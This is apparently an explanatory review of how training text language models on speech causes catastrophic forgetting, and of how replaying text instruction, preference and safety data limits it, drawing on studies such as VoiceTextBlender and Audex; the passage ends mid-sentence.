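# Replaying text instruction, preference and safety data while training a language model on speech

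## How speech training can erase what a text model learned

A speech language model takes speech as input and sometimes produces it as well. Developers nearly always start with a text language model, called the backbone, which already has a good deal of knowledge and can follow instructions, and train it further on recordings. The resulting model can be good at speech but much worse at text than the backbone. For example, it may fail at arithmetic problems that the backbone could solve, or ignore a request to answer in a certain format. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, which mixes text data of the kind the backbone was trained on into the speech training.

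### Two ways of feeding speech to a text model

A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in an embedding table. A recording is a waveform with no such units, and it has far more samples than its transcript has tokens. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to turn a recording into input that a text model can use.

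In the encoder-adapter design, a speech encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of continuous vectors. An adapter, usually a small network, then maps these vectors into the space of the backbone's text embeddings, and often shortens the sequence too. The backbone receives the adapted vectors next to the embeddings of any written words in the prompt. Peng, Puvvada and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceTextBlender*, write this as

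Y = LM(Cat(Adp(Enc(S)), Emb(X)))

where S is the speech, X the written part of the prompt, Cat joins the two sequences and Y is the text that comes out. Their encoder yields one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second question arrives as 125 vectors. The vocabulary stays as it was.

The discrete-token design makes speech more like text. *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) describes the usual method: extract features with an encoder trained on untranscribed recordings, sort the features into clusters, replace each slice of sound with its cluster number, and delete consecutive repeats. The cluster numbers become new entries in the backbone's vocabulary. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, added 10,000 of them to a Llama model. Such a backbone can also output speech tokens, which a separate network,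 the vocoder, turns back into sound. But every time the model produces a token, it must now divide probability between the new tokens and ordinary words.

### What the backbone knows and what transcription needs

A text model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on more selective data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts with the desired answers. Preference data consist of prompts with two or more answers and a record of which is better. Training on them makes the better kind of answer more likely, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety data teach the model to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that look similar, and they can be either SFT examples or preference data. Arora and colleagues note that the backbone has often been through instruction tuning or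 RLHF before developers attach a speech encoder to it. Speech training can therefore erase what the model learned at these later stages as well as what it learned from predicting text.

Instruction, preference and safety data teach a model which of the many fluent answers to a question it should usually give, in what form, and whether to answer at all. Transcription leaves almost no choice, because the recording fixes the output. In the transcription stage described by Hsiao and colleagues, the prompt is a written instruction such as "Please repeat the following words:", followed by the speech tokens, and the response is the transcript. The loss counts only the response. Peng and colleagues used one fixed instruction for each task and language across 32.8 million transcription and translation samples. Such data do little to train a model to attend to the finer wording of an instruction. If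 a recording contains a harmful request, the correct output is a transcript of the request, not a refusal.

A model that has learned to transcribe speech can do so even when the request calls for something else. When Peng and colleagues gave a purely spoken instruction to SALMONN, an earlier speech language model, it tended to transcribe the instruction instead of following it.

### One training step

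The mechanism is easiest to see in a single update. Write θ for the weights of the backbone, s for the gradient of the loss on a batch of speech examples, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the other way:

θ′ = θ − η s

Now take a text question that is not in the batch, and let t be the gradient of the loss on its correct answer. For a small step,

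change in text loss ≈ −η (t · s)

where t · s is the dot product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer and interference by the sign of this quantity. If it is positive, learning the speech example also improves the text answer. If it is negative, learning one means unlearning the other. Either can happen only because the two examples use some of the same weights.

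An invented case with two weights shows the sizes involved. Let s = (3, −1), t = (−1, 2) and η = 0.01. The dot product is −5, so the step lowers the speech loss by about 0.10 and raises the text loss by about 0.05. Nothing in the update opposes that rise, since the text question is not in the batch, and the next step may add to it. Suppose instead that the batch contains both examples with equal weight. The gradient is then their average, (1, 0.5), whose dot product with t is zero. The text loss stays where it was, while the speech loss still falls, though by 0.025 rather than 0.10. This is replay in miniature, including its price. (Real optimisers rescale gradients and real steps are not infinitely small, so the sums are only a sketch.)

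A model can still lose what it learned from text when speech training uses LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The added matrices act on text inputs as well as speech, so training them on speech can also change the model's answers to text.

These small disturbances can fail to cancel out over many steps. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that simple networks trained on one set of data and then another drastically lost what they had learned from the first, even after only a little training on the second. The same network can learn both sets if the examples are interleaved, so the loss is not caused by a lack of capacity. Hinton and colleagues had supposed in 1986 that the disturbances would mostly cancel out, according to the history in van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

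In an extreme recent case, described in *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to turn a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters into a live transcriber, which must decide at every moment whether to write a token or wait. After training on LibriSpeech, a set of English recordings, the standard version's perplexity on plain text rose from about 59 to about 229,000. (A perplexity of 59 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 59 equally likely tokens.) This version put 56% of its probability on two timing tokens that don't occur in written text. Leaving those tokens out of the calculation still gave a perplexity of about 50,000, so they account for less than a fifth of the rise on a logarithmic scale. The best variant, which handles timing separately, reached about 43,000. Takagi and colleagues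 suspect that the damage is partly due to the system combining audio and text embeddings during training, which makes plain text alone an unfamiliar input. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many questions the model would get wrong.

A text model that loses an ability during speech training may still have the knowledge behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small transformers learned sequences from an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences from the same grammar with some of its rules deleted. The old behaviour disappeared early, but the internal features that supported it deteriorated only after much longer training. Experiments on toy grammars cannot settle whether speech training works the same way. If it does, much of the early loss is suppression rather than erasure.

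### Where text ability is disrupted

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, looked inside the model for the damage caused by speech training. They chose LLaMA-Omni, an encoder-adapter system, because it leaves the vocabulary and embedding layers unchanged. They built it on Llama backbones of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained it on the first turns of spoken assistant dialogues, each with a written version of the query.

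They measured a weight's importance by how much the loss changes when that weight is set to zero. Testing every weight this way would take far too long, so they approximated the change with the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. To check the approximation, they set 3% of the weights to zero and measured perplexity on 500 held-out examples. For the 8B model with text input, perplexity started at 3.12. It rose to 3.19 after removing the 3% of weights with the lowest scores, to 5.47 after removing a random 3%, and to about 260,000 after removing the 3% with the highest scores. The scores therefore seem to identify weights that the model depends on.

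Wang and colleagues then compared how important each layer was for text before and after full fine-tuning on speech. In the 1B model, importance peaked in the later-middle layers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it peaked much earlier and dropped sharply in the layers that followed. In the 8B model, the pattern across layers changed less, but importance fell in every layer. In both models, the middle and last few layers lost relative importance, and the researchers propose this shift as the main cause of the lost text ability.

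The accuracy figures fit that explanation only loosely. On written questions, the 8B model fell from 84.7% to 80.0% on LLaMA Questions and from 58.7% to 55.7% on Web Questions. The 1B model's profile changed far more, but its accuracy fell less, from 74.0% to 73.3% and from 44.5% to 42.1%. If the shift between layers were the main cause, the 1B model should have lost more accuracy than the 8B model. The measure itself is also open to doubt, because gradients shrink when a model fits the scored data better. The removal test took its scores from a thirtieth of the training dialogues. If the layer profiles rest on the same sample, part of the fall in the 8B model's layer scores may reflect a better fit to those dialogues rather than damage. The study's two remedies, lower learning rates for the important layers and LoRA, brought the profiles back close to the original, but at 8B they recovered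 only between about a fifth and two thirds of the lost accuracy.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of text-only models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. Transcripts of read speech presumably contain few of the symbols that code or tables need, so speech training could cause similar forgetting, but only if it updates the output layer.

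The size of the loss varies widely between set-ups. Wang and colleagues saw drops of a few points. Hsiao and colleagues trained with discrete tokens in stages of transcription, speech synthesis and spoken question answering. Without replay, their model's text accuracy on LLaMA Questions fell from 70.0% to 14.3%. The two experiments differ in design, data and number of stages, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters most.

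### Replay and the alternatives to it

Riemer and colleagues trace replay to work by Lin and Murre in 1992 and Robins in 1995. In its basic form, the learner stores earlier examples and mixes them with new ones. This approximates training on everything seen so far, provided that the stored examples are representative of it. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports that mixing new and replayed experience almost eliminated forgetting in reinforcement learning. *Replay in Deep Learning* (2021) cites work from 2019 that used replay for continual language learning.

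In speech, *SSR* (2024) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a version that also trains on text-only data, with the stated aim of preserving the backbone's text abilities. Peng and colleagues took the idea from VILA, a model for images and text, and trained on text and speech together in one stage. In classic replay, a model trains again on its own past data, but developers of speech models often lack the data their backbone was trained on and have to find or generate a substitute.

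Replay is easy to confuse with joint pre-training because both mix speech and text, but replay starts from a finished backbone. Joint pre-training mixes the two while the model is acquiring its basic abilities, and it requires pre-training data and computing power that few groups have.

Freezing the backbone protects text ability because speech training cannot change its weights, but Peng and colleagues found that speech performance suffered. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) describes a variant that freezes the original layers, trains new ones between or around them, and needs no text data during speech training.

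Developers can also convert text prompts to synthetic speech and train on the audio. This keeps the variety of the original instructions and the quality of their answers, and teaches the model to follow spoken requests. But unless some prompts stay in writing, the model is not trained to answer written ones, so synthetic speech alone is not replay in the sense used here.

### The tests

*CapTrack* (2026) finds that most studies of forgetting test only a small part of what people use language models for. Speech studies repeatedly use MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and IFEval to test text skills, but none of these measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. WER and BLEU measure speech skills.

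- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. With four options, guessing gives 25%.
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words, with a score for the correct final number.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): a collection of difficult tasks, many of which take several steps of reasoning.
- IFEval: instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Prompt-level accuracy requires an answer to meet every instruction in the prompt; instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately.
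- WER (word error rate): word errors in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Lower is better.
- BLEU: the overlap in words and short phrases between a translation and a reference translation. Higher is better.

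## Training on text and speech together in one stage

VoiceTextBlender is one of the clearest tests of replay in speech fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues released the preprint in 2024 and published the paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. They trained a text model on speech data and text-only conversations at the same time, then repeated the training without the text-only conversations. The difference between the two models shows fairly directly what the text contributed.

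### The model and its loss

The 609-million-parameter speech encoder comes from Canary, an NVIDIA model for transcription and translation. The adapter has 52 million parameters in two Conformer layers, which combine attention with convolution, and starts from random values. The backbone is Google's Gemma with 2.5 billion parameters. Training updates all the parameters of the encoder and adapter, but adapts Gemma only through LoRA, with 36 million parameters in the self-attention and feed-forward layers.

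Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Gemma on 94,000 multi-turn conversations from the training data of Nemotron, an NVIDIA text model, then replayed the same conversations during speech training. They did not use Google's own chat version because they had no access to its fine-tuning data, and that would have made text scores before and after speech training harder to compare. The experiment therefore tests exact replay, which is probably the most favourable case.

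All the data share one loss:

L = −log P(Y | S, X; Θ)

As before, S is the speech, X is the written part of the prompt and Y is the answer; Θ is the set of trainable weights. The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. A text-only conversation has no S, and the loss counts only the assistant's turns. No term in the formula penalises forgetting, so any protection against it has to come from the choice of training examples.

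A text-only conversation also bypasses the encoder and the adapter, so it can train only the LoRA matrices. Any conflict between speech and text gradients therefore arises in those matrices.

### Five sources of data

Training ran for 100,000 steps and took 20 hours on 64 A100 GPUs. When the training program assembled a batch, it drew each type of data with a fixed probability:

| Data | Examples | Hours of audio | Share of draws |
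|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only conversations (Nemotron) | 94,000 | none | 0.1500 |
| Transcription and translation (Canary) | 32.8 million | 85,000 | 0.7556 |
| Written questions about a recording | 4.1 million | 20,000 | 0.0378 |
| Mixed prompts made from Alpaca | 55,300 | 85 | 0.0189 |
| Mixed prompts made from Magpie | 254,500 | 461 | 0.0378 |

The 0.15 is a share of draws, which may differ from the share of examples because each GPU took four speech examples at a time but only one text conversation.

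Transcription covers English, German, Spanish and French, and translation is between English and each of the other three. Peng and colleagues made the questions about recordings by giving transcripts to a larger Gemma model, which wrote one question and one answer for each transcript. This method provides a lot of real audio from varied settings, but the questions are similar to each other and the answers tend to be short. The questions are also always written, so a model trained only on this data does not learn to follow spoken instructions.

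The mixed prompts fill that gap. They start from Alpaca and Magpie, two public sets of written instructions with answers. The procedure picks a random run of neighbouring sentences in a prompt and replaces it with a recording made by a speech synthesiser. Suppose the prompt is, "I am cooking for six people. Two of them don't eat meat. Suggest a main course." If the procedure picks only the second sentence, the model receives that sentence as audio and the other two as text. It trains on the original prompt's answer. If the run covers all three sentences, the prompt is pure speech. Peng and colleagues used a single synthesiser, so the audio has little acoustic variety.

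When Peng and colleagues removed the text-only conversations from training, they kept the roughly 310,000 mixed prompts, which count as speech data because each contains some audio. The speech-only model therefore still saw varied instructions, often partly written, with full written answers.

### Results with and without the text

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of training. Joint SFT is the full recipe. Speech-only SFT drops the text-only conversations. The frozen-backbone version also drops them and trains the encoder and adapter without LoRA. The two-stage version keeps the backbone frozen for 100,000 steps and then adds LoRA for another 15,000, again on speech data only.

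| Test | Joint SFT | Speech-only SFT | Frozen backbone | Two-stage, speech-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 23.6 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 6.8 |
| IFEval, written (%) | 22.4 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| BBH (%) | 30.0 | 0.2 | 33.2 | 26.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 34.8 | 24.6 | 35.5 | 25.9 |
| WER, English | 7.90 | 7.83 | 9.96 | 8.92 |
| WER, mean of four languages | 6.26 | 6.20 | 8.81 | 7.24 |
| BLEU, English to German | 29.6 | 30.6 | 21.5 | 26.3 |
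| BLEU, mean of three from English | 30.2 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| BLEU, mean of three into English | 31.9 | 31.6 | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| Questions on financial recordings, SPGI (%) | 82.8 | 82.8 | 2.8 | 66.6 |
| Questions on spoken passages, SQuAD 2.0 (%) | 68.4 | 68.7 | 12.1 | 52.9 |
| Speech chat, AIR-Bench (GPT-4 rating) | 6.31 | 6.26 | 3.22 | 5.29 |
| IFEval, spoken (%) | 19.1 | 18.1 | 15.0 | 13.5 |

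On the four written tests, the frozen backbone's scores are also the scores of the text model before any speech training.

Speech-only SFT almost eliminated the model's ability on GSM8K and BBH and lowered its MMLU score to chance. The LoRA matrices that caused this loss are about 1.4% of the size of the backbone. Training the same matrices with the text-only conversations in the mixture taught the model speech about equally well and preserved most of its text ability. GSM8K fell by 1.2 points rather than 22.4, and MMLU by 0.7 rather than 11.

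The speech-only model's BBH score of 0.2% is far below what guessing should achieve, since many BBH tasks have only a few possible answers. The model must mostly have failed to produce anything the scoring program could recognise as an answer, so it may have kept some reasoning ability that the score doesn't reflect. But its MMLU score gives reason to doubt that it kept much. MMLU is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the four options, which doesn't require an answer in any particular form, and the model still did no better than chance.

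Peng and colleagues conclude that joint SFT preserves the backbone's text performance, which is nearly right. BBH fell by 3.2 points, about a tenth of its starting value, and the test has more than 6,000 questions, so chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the drop. It could more easily explain the 1.5-point rise on written IFEval, which amounts to about eight prompts. Peng and colleagues report only one training run for each condition, so the variation between runs is unknown. That variation is very unlikely to explain the collapse of GSM8K, but it could explain many of the small differences.

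The backbone was weak. It scored 35.5% on MMLU, only about ten points better than guessing, so its score had little room to fall. It answered a quarter of the GSM8K questions correctly. We can't tell from these results how well joint SFT protects abilities that only a much stronger model has, such as long chains of reasoning.

Adding text also did little harm to speech performance. English WER was 0.07 higher with joint SFT than with speech-only SFT, and English-to-German BLEU was a point lower, but Spanish-to-English BLEU was 0.7 higher and the model followed slightly more spoken instructions. The joint model was also reasonably good at speech for its time. Its English WER of 7.90 was better than the 8.78 of Qwen2-Audio, a model with 7 billion parameters, although Qwen2-Audio did better on AIR-Bench, which includes questions about emotion and speaker identity. The spoken IFEval scores should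 be read with some caution because Peng and colleagues made the test recordings with the same synthesiser that had voiced the mixed prompts.

Freezing the backbone kept all of the model's text ability but left it much worse at speech tasks. It could still transcribe tolerably, but it could answer hardly any questions about recordings. The GPT-4o judge gave no credit to answers that merely copied the passage, so the frozen model may often have transcribed when it should have answered.

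The two-stage version did not work well, though it was a reasonable compromise to try because the adapter has already learned to produce usable input by the time the backbone starts to change. After 15,000 steps with LoRA, the MMLU score was close to chance and the GSM8K score had fallen by almost three quarters, while BBH and IFEval fell less. Speech performance was also worse than with joint SFT.

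The ablation is strong evidence for including text, but weak evidence for training in a single stage. The single-stage and two-stage versions without text both lost text ability, but Peng and colleagues did not train a two-stage version with text, which might have matched or beaten joint SFT. They also tried only one mixing ratio, so the experiment doesn't show whether 15% of draws is more text than necessary or less than ideal.

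The experiment did not test refusals or other aligned behaviour. Neither the backbone nor the final model went through preference training, and Peng and colleagues warn that the lack of RLHF may lead to unexpected output. Because the model had no preference-trained behaviour to lose, even perfect text scores would not show whether joint SFT preserves it.

### Conversations over several turns

Peng and colleagues claim that joint training does more than preserve the model's existing abilities. Every speech example in their data has one request and one answer, and only the text-only conversations have several turns. Yet the joint model can apparently hold a conversation in which the user switches between speech and writing.

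In the main demonstration, the user supplies a recording and asks in writing for three suggestions, and the model gives advice about a headache. When the user writes "Give one more suggestion", the model adds a fourth item, correctly numbered. The last request is only a recording, and the model responds with ways to find a doctor near Santa Clara. To do this, the model has to use earlier turns that contain audio, which no training example had required.

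This is plausible, since speech and text enter the backbone as vectors in the same space and within the same chat format. But the evidence consists of selected examples. Peng and colleagues don't report a score for multi-turn conversations, a count of failures, or the speech-only model's responses to the same requests. The backbone had also learned to hold multi-turn conversations before speech training began, so the replayed text may have only preserved that skill while the adapter let the model apply it to speech.

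Their other demonstrations include transcription when the user says "write down" instead of "transcribe", translation from Spanish to French (a pair absent from the training data), and answers about a recording of two people talking over each other. These are harder to attribute to the text-only conversations, because the mixed prompts in the speech data also contain varied instructions.

### Larger backbones and longer recipes

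The closest follow-up on a strong backbone is Audex, an NVIDIA model described in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) built it on Nemotron-Cascade-2, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They replayed the backbone's own fine-tuning data, as Peng and colleagues had done, but on a very different scale. Text-only data make up 303 billion of the 478 billion tokens in the collection. They also trained the whole language model rather than LoRA matrices, and taught it to generate speech, music and other sounds.

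Kong and colleagues trained Audex in stages, starting from a backbone already fine-tuned on text. They first trained only the adapters and the embeddings of the new audio tokens. They then trained the model on audio generation, with text making up 59% of the tokens. The next stage added transcription, translation and questions about audio, and raised the share of text to 69%.

The preliminary stage left the text side of the model unchanged, so the scores after that stage can serve as a baseline. The model scored 78.9% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 73.8% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 93.2% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. After both joint stages, it scored 77.5%, 73.8% and 91.7%. On these tests, the backbone kept nearly all of its text ability, even though it started out much stronger than Gemma.

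Kong and colleagues then applied text-only reinforcement learning, much as the developers of the original backbone had done, and compared the two finished models. They describe the regression as marginal or absent, which fits most but not all of the text tests. On IFBench, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints, Audex scored 77.8% against the backbone's 82.9%. On finding facts hidden in a million-token text, it scored 83.4% against 99.0%. The IFBench drop is particularly relevant to replay because instruction following is one of the abilities the replayed data should protect.

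There is no speech-only version of Audex, so it is unknown how much replay reduced the decline in text ability. The closest available evidence is that text scores declined considerably when the last stage used 56% text instead of 69%. Kong and colleagues suspect that transcription and question answering need more text data alongside them than audio generation does, because the first two also train the model to output text.

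Kong and colleagues also tried training in a single stage, with less encouraging results. On most tests the single-stage model came close to the staged one, with 78.4% against 77.5% on MMLU-Pro and an identical 52.4% on IFBench before reinforcement learning. But it could barely find facts hidden in long texts, scoring 6.0% at 256,000 tokens, compared with 99.3% for the staged model. Training was also unstable. With 75% text, scores on text tests fell sharply a little past the halfway point, and they fell again when the team resumed from a checkpoint before the drop with different random seeds. Raising the text share to 88% stopped the collapse, but the long-text problem remained.

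This conflicts with VoiceTextBlender less than it might seem. The single-stage version of Audex started from a base model with no text fine-tuning, so it had to learn to follow instructions and handle audio at the same time. VoiceTextBlender started joint SFT from a Gemma model that had already been through text fine-tuning, and in that respect it was closer to the staged version of Audex. Together, the two studies suggest that it helps to finish teaching text skills first and then keep rehearsing them during speech training.

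Replay can also fail when developers update the wrong weights. In the preliminary stage of Audex, the main recipe kept the embeddings of ordinary text tokens fixed. When Kong and colleagues trained these embeddings as well, with text-only data in the mixture, AIME 2025 fell from 93.2% to 71.8% and MMLU-Pro from 78.9% to 71.2%. A version with a higher share of text scored only 59.7% on MMLU-Pro. The scores partly recovered early in the next stage but remained below those of the main recipe. The learning rate in the preliminary stage was a hundred times higher than in later stages, which may partly explain the drop.

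Audex also scored 99.6% on a safety test using spoken harmful requests from a set called AdvBench. VoiceTextBlender has no result of this kind. But in the test, Audex first transcribed each request and then answered the transcript as text, so the score is mostly evidence about refusals in text.

*NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026), a competition entry, uses a method closer to VoiceTextBlender's. It trains LoRA matrices on a frozen Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, first on text and then on speech and text together, and reports that adding text consistently improved the final model. The text in the first step consists of translation and question answering. If the joint step uses the same kind of text, the gain may come from extra training on those tasks rather than from preserving general abilities.

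*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a model that can listen and speak at the same time. Its developers convert most of their text data to synthetic speech, but keep one portion of the pre-training text as text during SFT, with a loss weight of 0.5. They credit this portion with preserving the model's text ability. This replay is much narrower than replaying 94,000 varied conversations.

Researchers do not fully agree on when joint training should begin. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), from the Chinese company JD.com, presents a system with 48.9 billion parameters that is trained on a mix of speech and text from an intermediate stage of pre-training through SFT and preference training. Its developers argue that starting early prevents forgetting, though they claim only that their recipe eases the problem "to a certain extent". Kong and colleagues got strong results without any speech in pre-training.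 The systems differ in backbone, data and tests, so settling the question would require training the same backbone both ways.

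## Replaying a small sample at each training stage

Peng and colleagues drew text-only conversations 15% of the time in a single stage of training. Hsiao and colleagues used far less text, about 0.5% of the examples, and spread it over three stages that each taught the model a different skill. Their model lost most of its ability to answer written questions when trained without this text, but kept most of it when trained with the text. The gap is too large to be due to chance. It is harder to say how much of it is due to replay, because the run without replay went badly in almost every respect.

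### The sampling rule

Let D₀ be the text data from which the backbone learned, and let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the new data for the three stages. In stage i, the model trains on

D′ᵢ = Dᵢ ∪ Sample(D₀, s|Dᵢ|) ∪ … ∪ Sample(Dᵢ₋₁, s|Dᵢ|)

where |Dᵢ| is the number of examples in the new set, Sample(D, k) picks k examples at random from D, and s is the sampling ratio. The rule draws on every earlier set, so the later stages replay speech data as well as text. The size of each sample depends on the size of the new set and not on how large the old one was. Hsiao and colleagues set s to 0.005.

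Suppose a stage has 100,000 new examples. If it is the first stage, the rule adds 500 text examples. If it is the third, the rule adds 500 text examples and 500 from each of the two earlier stages. In the third stage, text makes up 0.49% of the 101,500 examples, and all the replayed data make up just under 1.5%.

Most updates therefore contained no text. The batch size was 4 in the first two stages and 1 in the last. If those figures describe the whole system rather than each of its four GPUs, a text example appeared in about one batch in 50 in the first two stages and one in 200 in the last. In the earlier two-weight example, the text gradient cancelled the damage within the same update, but here an occasional text update has to make up for the effects of many speech updates.

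Replaying so little text is very unlikely to have retaught the model what it knew, because a few hundred random instructions for every 100,000 speech examples will not contain the answers to many trivia questions. If replay preserved those answers, it must have done so mainly by continuing to train the model to answer written questions, or by limiting drift in the relevant weights.

Meta has not released Llama's original training data, so Hsiao and colleagues used Magpie-Air as D₀. Magpie-Air is a public set of instructions and answers generated by a related Llama model.

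### The three stages

The backbone is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct without its image encoder. It had already been instruction-tuned, so unlike VoiceTextBlender's Gemma, it had a good deal of instruction-following ability to lose.

| Stage | Source of the data | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | Written instruction and a recording | Transcript |
| Speech synthesis | The same LibriSpeech pairs | Written instruction and a written sentence | The sentence, with each word first as text and then as speech tokens |
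| Spoken question answering | Magpie-Air, voiced by a synthesiser | Spoken question | Transcript of the question, written answer, then the answer again with text and speech alternating word by word |

The alternation helps the model learn to speak. Hsiao and colleagues found that training often failed to converge without it. For the last stage, they removed long examples and those on topics such as mathematics and code, which are awkward to read aloud.

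They trained LoRA matrices of rank 64 in the self-attention layers and updated the embedding layer, the output layer and the last five self-attention layers in full. Adding speech tokens to the vocabulary requires some training of the embedding and output layers. This training can also change the parts of the model that represent ordinary words, and training those parts at a high rate harmed Audex.

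### Results on written and spoken questions

Hsiao and colleagues used three sets of factual questions, each in a written and a spoken version, and tested instruction following with written IFEval prompts. A response to a factual question counts as correct if it contains the right answer. A separate speech recogniser transcribes spoken responses before they are scored. The table also includes linear merging, one of the alternatives to replay discussed below.

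| Test (accuracy, %) | Backbone | No replay | Merging only | Replay | Replay, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Questions, written | 70.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| Web Questions, written | 61.5 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 55.2 | 56.4 |
| Trivia QA, written | 78.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| IFEval, prompt level | 67.1 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| IFEval, instruction level | 77.1 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
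| LLaMA Questions, speech to text | – | 7.3 | 9.0 | 50.3 | 44.7 |
| Web Questions, speech to text | – | 1.5 | 1.1 | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| Trivia QA, speech to text | – | 3.1 | 3.9 | 25.2 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA Questions, speech to speech | – | 8.0 | 7.7 | 28.7 | 16.7 |
| Web Questions, speech to speech | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Trivia QA, speech to speech | – | 1.9 | 1.1 | 11.1 | 5.2 |

Replay protected factual answers much better than instruction following. It prevented 93% of the loss on LLaMA Questions, 89% on Web Questions and 83% on Trivia QA, but only 66% on IFEval. The IFEval figure is also 66% when each instruction counts separately, so the strictness of prompt-level scoring doesn't explain the difference. However, a rambling answer in the wrong format still scores a point on the factual tests if it contains the right name, whereas IFEval checks little except form.

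Other work also suggests that instruction following is fragile. *Speech-IFEval* (2025) tested instruction following separately from speech recognition and found large losses in most speech models built on instruction-tuned backbones. The forgetting rates for LTU-AS and SALMONN were −54.9 and −50.2, although the developers of both had used LoRA partly to limit forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) studied text-only fine-tuning and found that most of the decline came in tests where the model has to write something, such as IFEval, coding, mathematics and refusals. Scores on tests with fixed options, such as MMLU, stayed comparatively stable. A developer who checked a replay recipe only with factual questions could therefore easily overestimate how well it worked. Even good scores may not mean that aligned behaviour has survived.

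The worst losses came in the speech-synthesis stage. Hsiao and colleagues don't explain why, but the data format may be the reason, since this is the only stage in which the whole prompt is text, as in the text tests. In the transcription stage, the model can learn a new response to recordings without changing its response to text. In the synthesis stage, it learns to respond to text by reading it aloud, which conflicts with answering a written question.

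Accuracy on written questions then rose slightly during the last stage, even without replay. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that the written answers in the spoken question data helped restore some of the model's earlier knowledge.

### Why spoken answers improved too

Replay raised accuracy on spoken LLaMA Questions from 7.3% to 50.3% when the model answered in text. The response format of the last stage helps explain why a method meant to protect text ability had this effect. The model transcribes the question and writes an answer before speaking, so if it can no longer answer the question in writing, its spoken answer will also be wrong, even if it transcribed the question correctly.

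The figures fit this account fairly well. On Web Questions, the model without replay answered 42% as many spoken questions correctly as written ones, and the model with replay answered 44% as many. On Trivia QA, this ratio fell from 52% to 38% with replay. If replay had mainly improved speech recognition, both ratios should have risen clearly. On LLaMA Questions the ratio did rise, from 51% to 76%, so better speech recognition may have contributed there. However, the ratios for the model without replay are based on very few correct answers, so they are weak evidence.

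Even with replay, the model was much worse at spoken questions than at written ones. On Trivia QA, it answered 66.4% of written questions correctly. When the questions were spoken, it answered 25.2% correctly in text and 11.1% in speech. Much of the remaining loss must occur when the model interprets the recording or produces the audio, and more text data would probably help little with either.

### How fair the comparison is

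The run without replay was a poor baseline because it failed at spoken question answering, the task it had just been trained on. No developer would release such a model, and presumably they would keep changing the recipe. Leaving out the text data in the VoiceTextBlender experiment damaged only text ability, but in this run text and speech ability both collapsed. It is therefore impossible to tell from the results whether replay reduces speech ability.

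In the last stage, Hsiao and colleagues replayed transcription and synthesis examples as well as text, and they did not train a version that replayed text alone. Replaying a small sample of old speech data can have a large effect. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a multilingual transcription model that learned Ukrainian after 28 other languages. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its WER on Spanish from 4.09% to 90.34%, and replaying 1,000 recordings per language brought it back to 4.82%. Some of the improvement on spoken questions may therefore come from the replayed speech. The replayed speech is less likely to explain the improvement on written questions, since neither transcription nor synthesis gives practice in answering them.

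Another concern is that Magpie-Air supplied both the replay text and the spoken questions. The model with replay was trained on the written form of the last task during the two earlier stages, which might have given it an advantage. But the model without replay was also trained on answers from Magpie-Air in the last stage, in far larger numbers than replay supplied, and it still scored 14.3% on written LLaMA Questions. Answers from that source were therefore not enough to restore its performance on written questions. Its training in these stages included no written questions that called for written answers, so the format of the replayed examples may have mattered more than their content.

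Hsiao and colleagues compared replay with two remedies that developers can apply after training, and both had rather timid settings. Model merging combines the weights of several checkpoints. In the linear version, the result was

θ = 0.02 θ₀ + 0.03 θ₁ + 0.05 θ₂ + 0.9 θ₃

where θ₀ is the original backbone and the others are the checkpoints after each stage. With nine tenths of the weight on the most damaged checkpoint, merging could hardly be expected to restore much. Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, also gave the last checkpoint a weight of 0.9.

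The other remedy weakens the LoRA matrices. A layer with LoRA computes
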